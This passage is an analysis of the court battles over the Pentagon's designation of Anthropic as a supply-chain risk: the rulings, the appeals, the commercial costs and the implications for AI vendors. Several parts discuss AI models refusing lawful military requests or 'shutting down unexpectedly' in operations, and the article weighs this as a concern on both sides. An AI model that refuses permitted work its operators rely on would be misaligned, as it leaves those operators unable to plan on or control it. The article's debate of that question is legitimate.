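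The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo supported her conclusion, because in it Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. Lin also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic about the accusations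 and let it respond before acting.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

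The judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them, a question that the law firm Jones Walker singled out. Lin had found that Anthropic could do nothing after delivery. But every AI company affects its models before delivery, by training them. By asking about that period too, the judges had already raised the argument on which Anthropic would lose.

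At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had reasoned that every large model is opaque in this way, so opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

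The judges divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for its conclusion that Claude presented the kind of risk the 2018 law covers. In the majority's view, a company can "manipulate" a model by shaping it through training, whatever its motive. On that reading, Claude's trained refusals could count against Anthropic, and the Pentagon did not have to show that the company was an enemy or meant harm.

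Henderson dissented, arguing that restrictions a company announces and enforces openly are not sabotage, and that calling them a supply-chain risk applies the law well beyond its purpose.

The statute's wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". Software that refuses an order also creates a problem for a commander, even if the developer meant well. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress's statements about the law point to different threats.

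Henderson's reading is better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers usually read a general word in such a list as covering only similar things. The majority's reading also covers too much. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, including ones the Pentagon would presumably want refused, such as a stranger's request for help making a nerve agent. If all such training is manipulation, the law leaves it to the defence secretary's judgement to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones.

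### Was it the refusal or the criticism?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin thought it was retaliating for Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The courts disagree less than it seems, because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under the 2018 law. That designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain, and Anthropic's refusal alone could explain it. Lin also considered Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic. A dispute over military terms cannot explain why the Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the commercial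 ban.

The courts' rulings on procedure are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Five weeks earlier, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the same court had held that the government must normally give notice before it labels a firm a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision. Urgency may explain the difference, because the 2018 law lets an agency act first and hear objections afterwards when national security requires it. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after the designation, so it is hard to see why it could not have taken a week or two to hear Anthropic's answer first.

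Together, the two rulings exclude Anthropic only from Pentagon work. The surviving designation keeps contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April. Lin's ruling lets the same contractors use it for their other work and lets civilian agencies buy it.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back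 Anthropic*.

The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more plausible than usual. If the full court does agree to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders.

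The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so Lin's August decision may not be final either.

### What refusing cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

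These are Anthropic's own figures, and it had good reason to make the damage look large. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was by then protecting Anthropic from most of the measures. She was probably right, but the injunction also means that nobody knows what the full ban would have done.

Anthropic was large enough to afford to refuse the government's terms and to hire lawyers, who obtained an injunction within three weeks of filing. A start-up that sells mainly to the armed forces might go bankrupt before a judge heard its case. Its reviewers would know this when assessing a contract, and some would find reasons to approve it.

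### What other companies' reviewers face now

A reviewer who thinks a military use is unsafe can ask for a limit in the contract, a refusal trained into the model, or no deal at all. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the trained refusal riskier for the company because, under the majority's reading, a safeguard that reliably stops a user is also evidence that the developer "manipulates" its product. This is unfortunate for a developer that cannot access the network and has little else to rely on.

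Even so, the Pentagon will not necessarily designate every company whose model refuses something. It has accepted OpenAI's agreement, in which the company says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. But it could now threaten a designation in any later dispute about them. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

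Both have an interest in the outcome and could be exaggerating. The Pentagon could always decline to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, and Lin's ruling doesn't change that. But a supplier that refuses the government's terms now also has to consider the risk of a designation, which publicly states that the company endangers national security and stops other contractors from using its product in their defence work.

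The First Amendment may give little protection to a company that quietly refuses a term because of a researcher's confidential memo. Lin protected Anthropic partly because it had objected publicly, whereas this company would have said nothing in public for the government to retaliate against. It could still argue that its refusal does not fit the definition in the 2010 law. But under the 2018 law, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, the refusal and the restrictions may be enough for the government to act against it.

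Anthropic's bargaining power also depended on its competitors. Hegseth could issue his ultimatum because he had other vendors to turn to, and OpenAI signed within hours of Trump's order. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused the same term, the Pentagon could hardly have declared every leading American AI company a supply-chain risk. A company's reviewers can decide what their own firm sells, but they cannot stop the military from getting a similar model elsewhere. Refusing may still be worthwhile if the replacement is less suited to the use, or if the argument leads Congress to write a rule.

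### The military's worry about depending on a vendor

The Pentagon's position could hold even if Anthropic meant no harm. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

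In a declaration to Lin's court, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, Michael's claim shows why officers might worry, because nobody could sensibly plan an air defence that depended on phoning Anthropic for permission. If Anthropic wanted to allow exceptions, it should have agreed on them in advance.

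Unexpected refusals are a more realistic danger than a vendor withdrawing in the middle of a battle, because the tendency to refuse is already in the model when the Pentagon receives it. Anthropic cannot switch off a delivered copy of Claude. If the company withdrew, the Pentagon would keep a working model that slowly became outdated, and it would have time to find another.

Both problems have less drastic remedies than a designation. A contract could require the supplier to give six months' notice before it stops providing new versions, and to help the military switch to a competitor, as Amodei had offered to do. It could also require the supplier to list the kinds of request its model will refuse, and to let the military test them in exercises. An officer who has seen the model decline to pick targets on its own will not build a plan that relies on it to do so. The Pentagon would still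 face refusals that nobody had thought to test for, as it does with every supplier.
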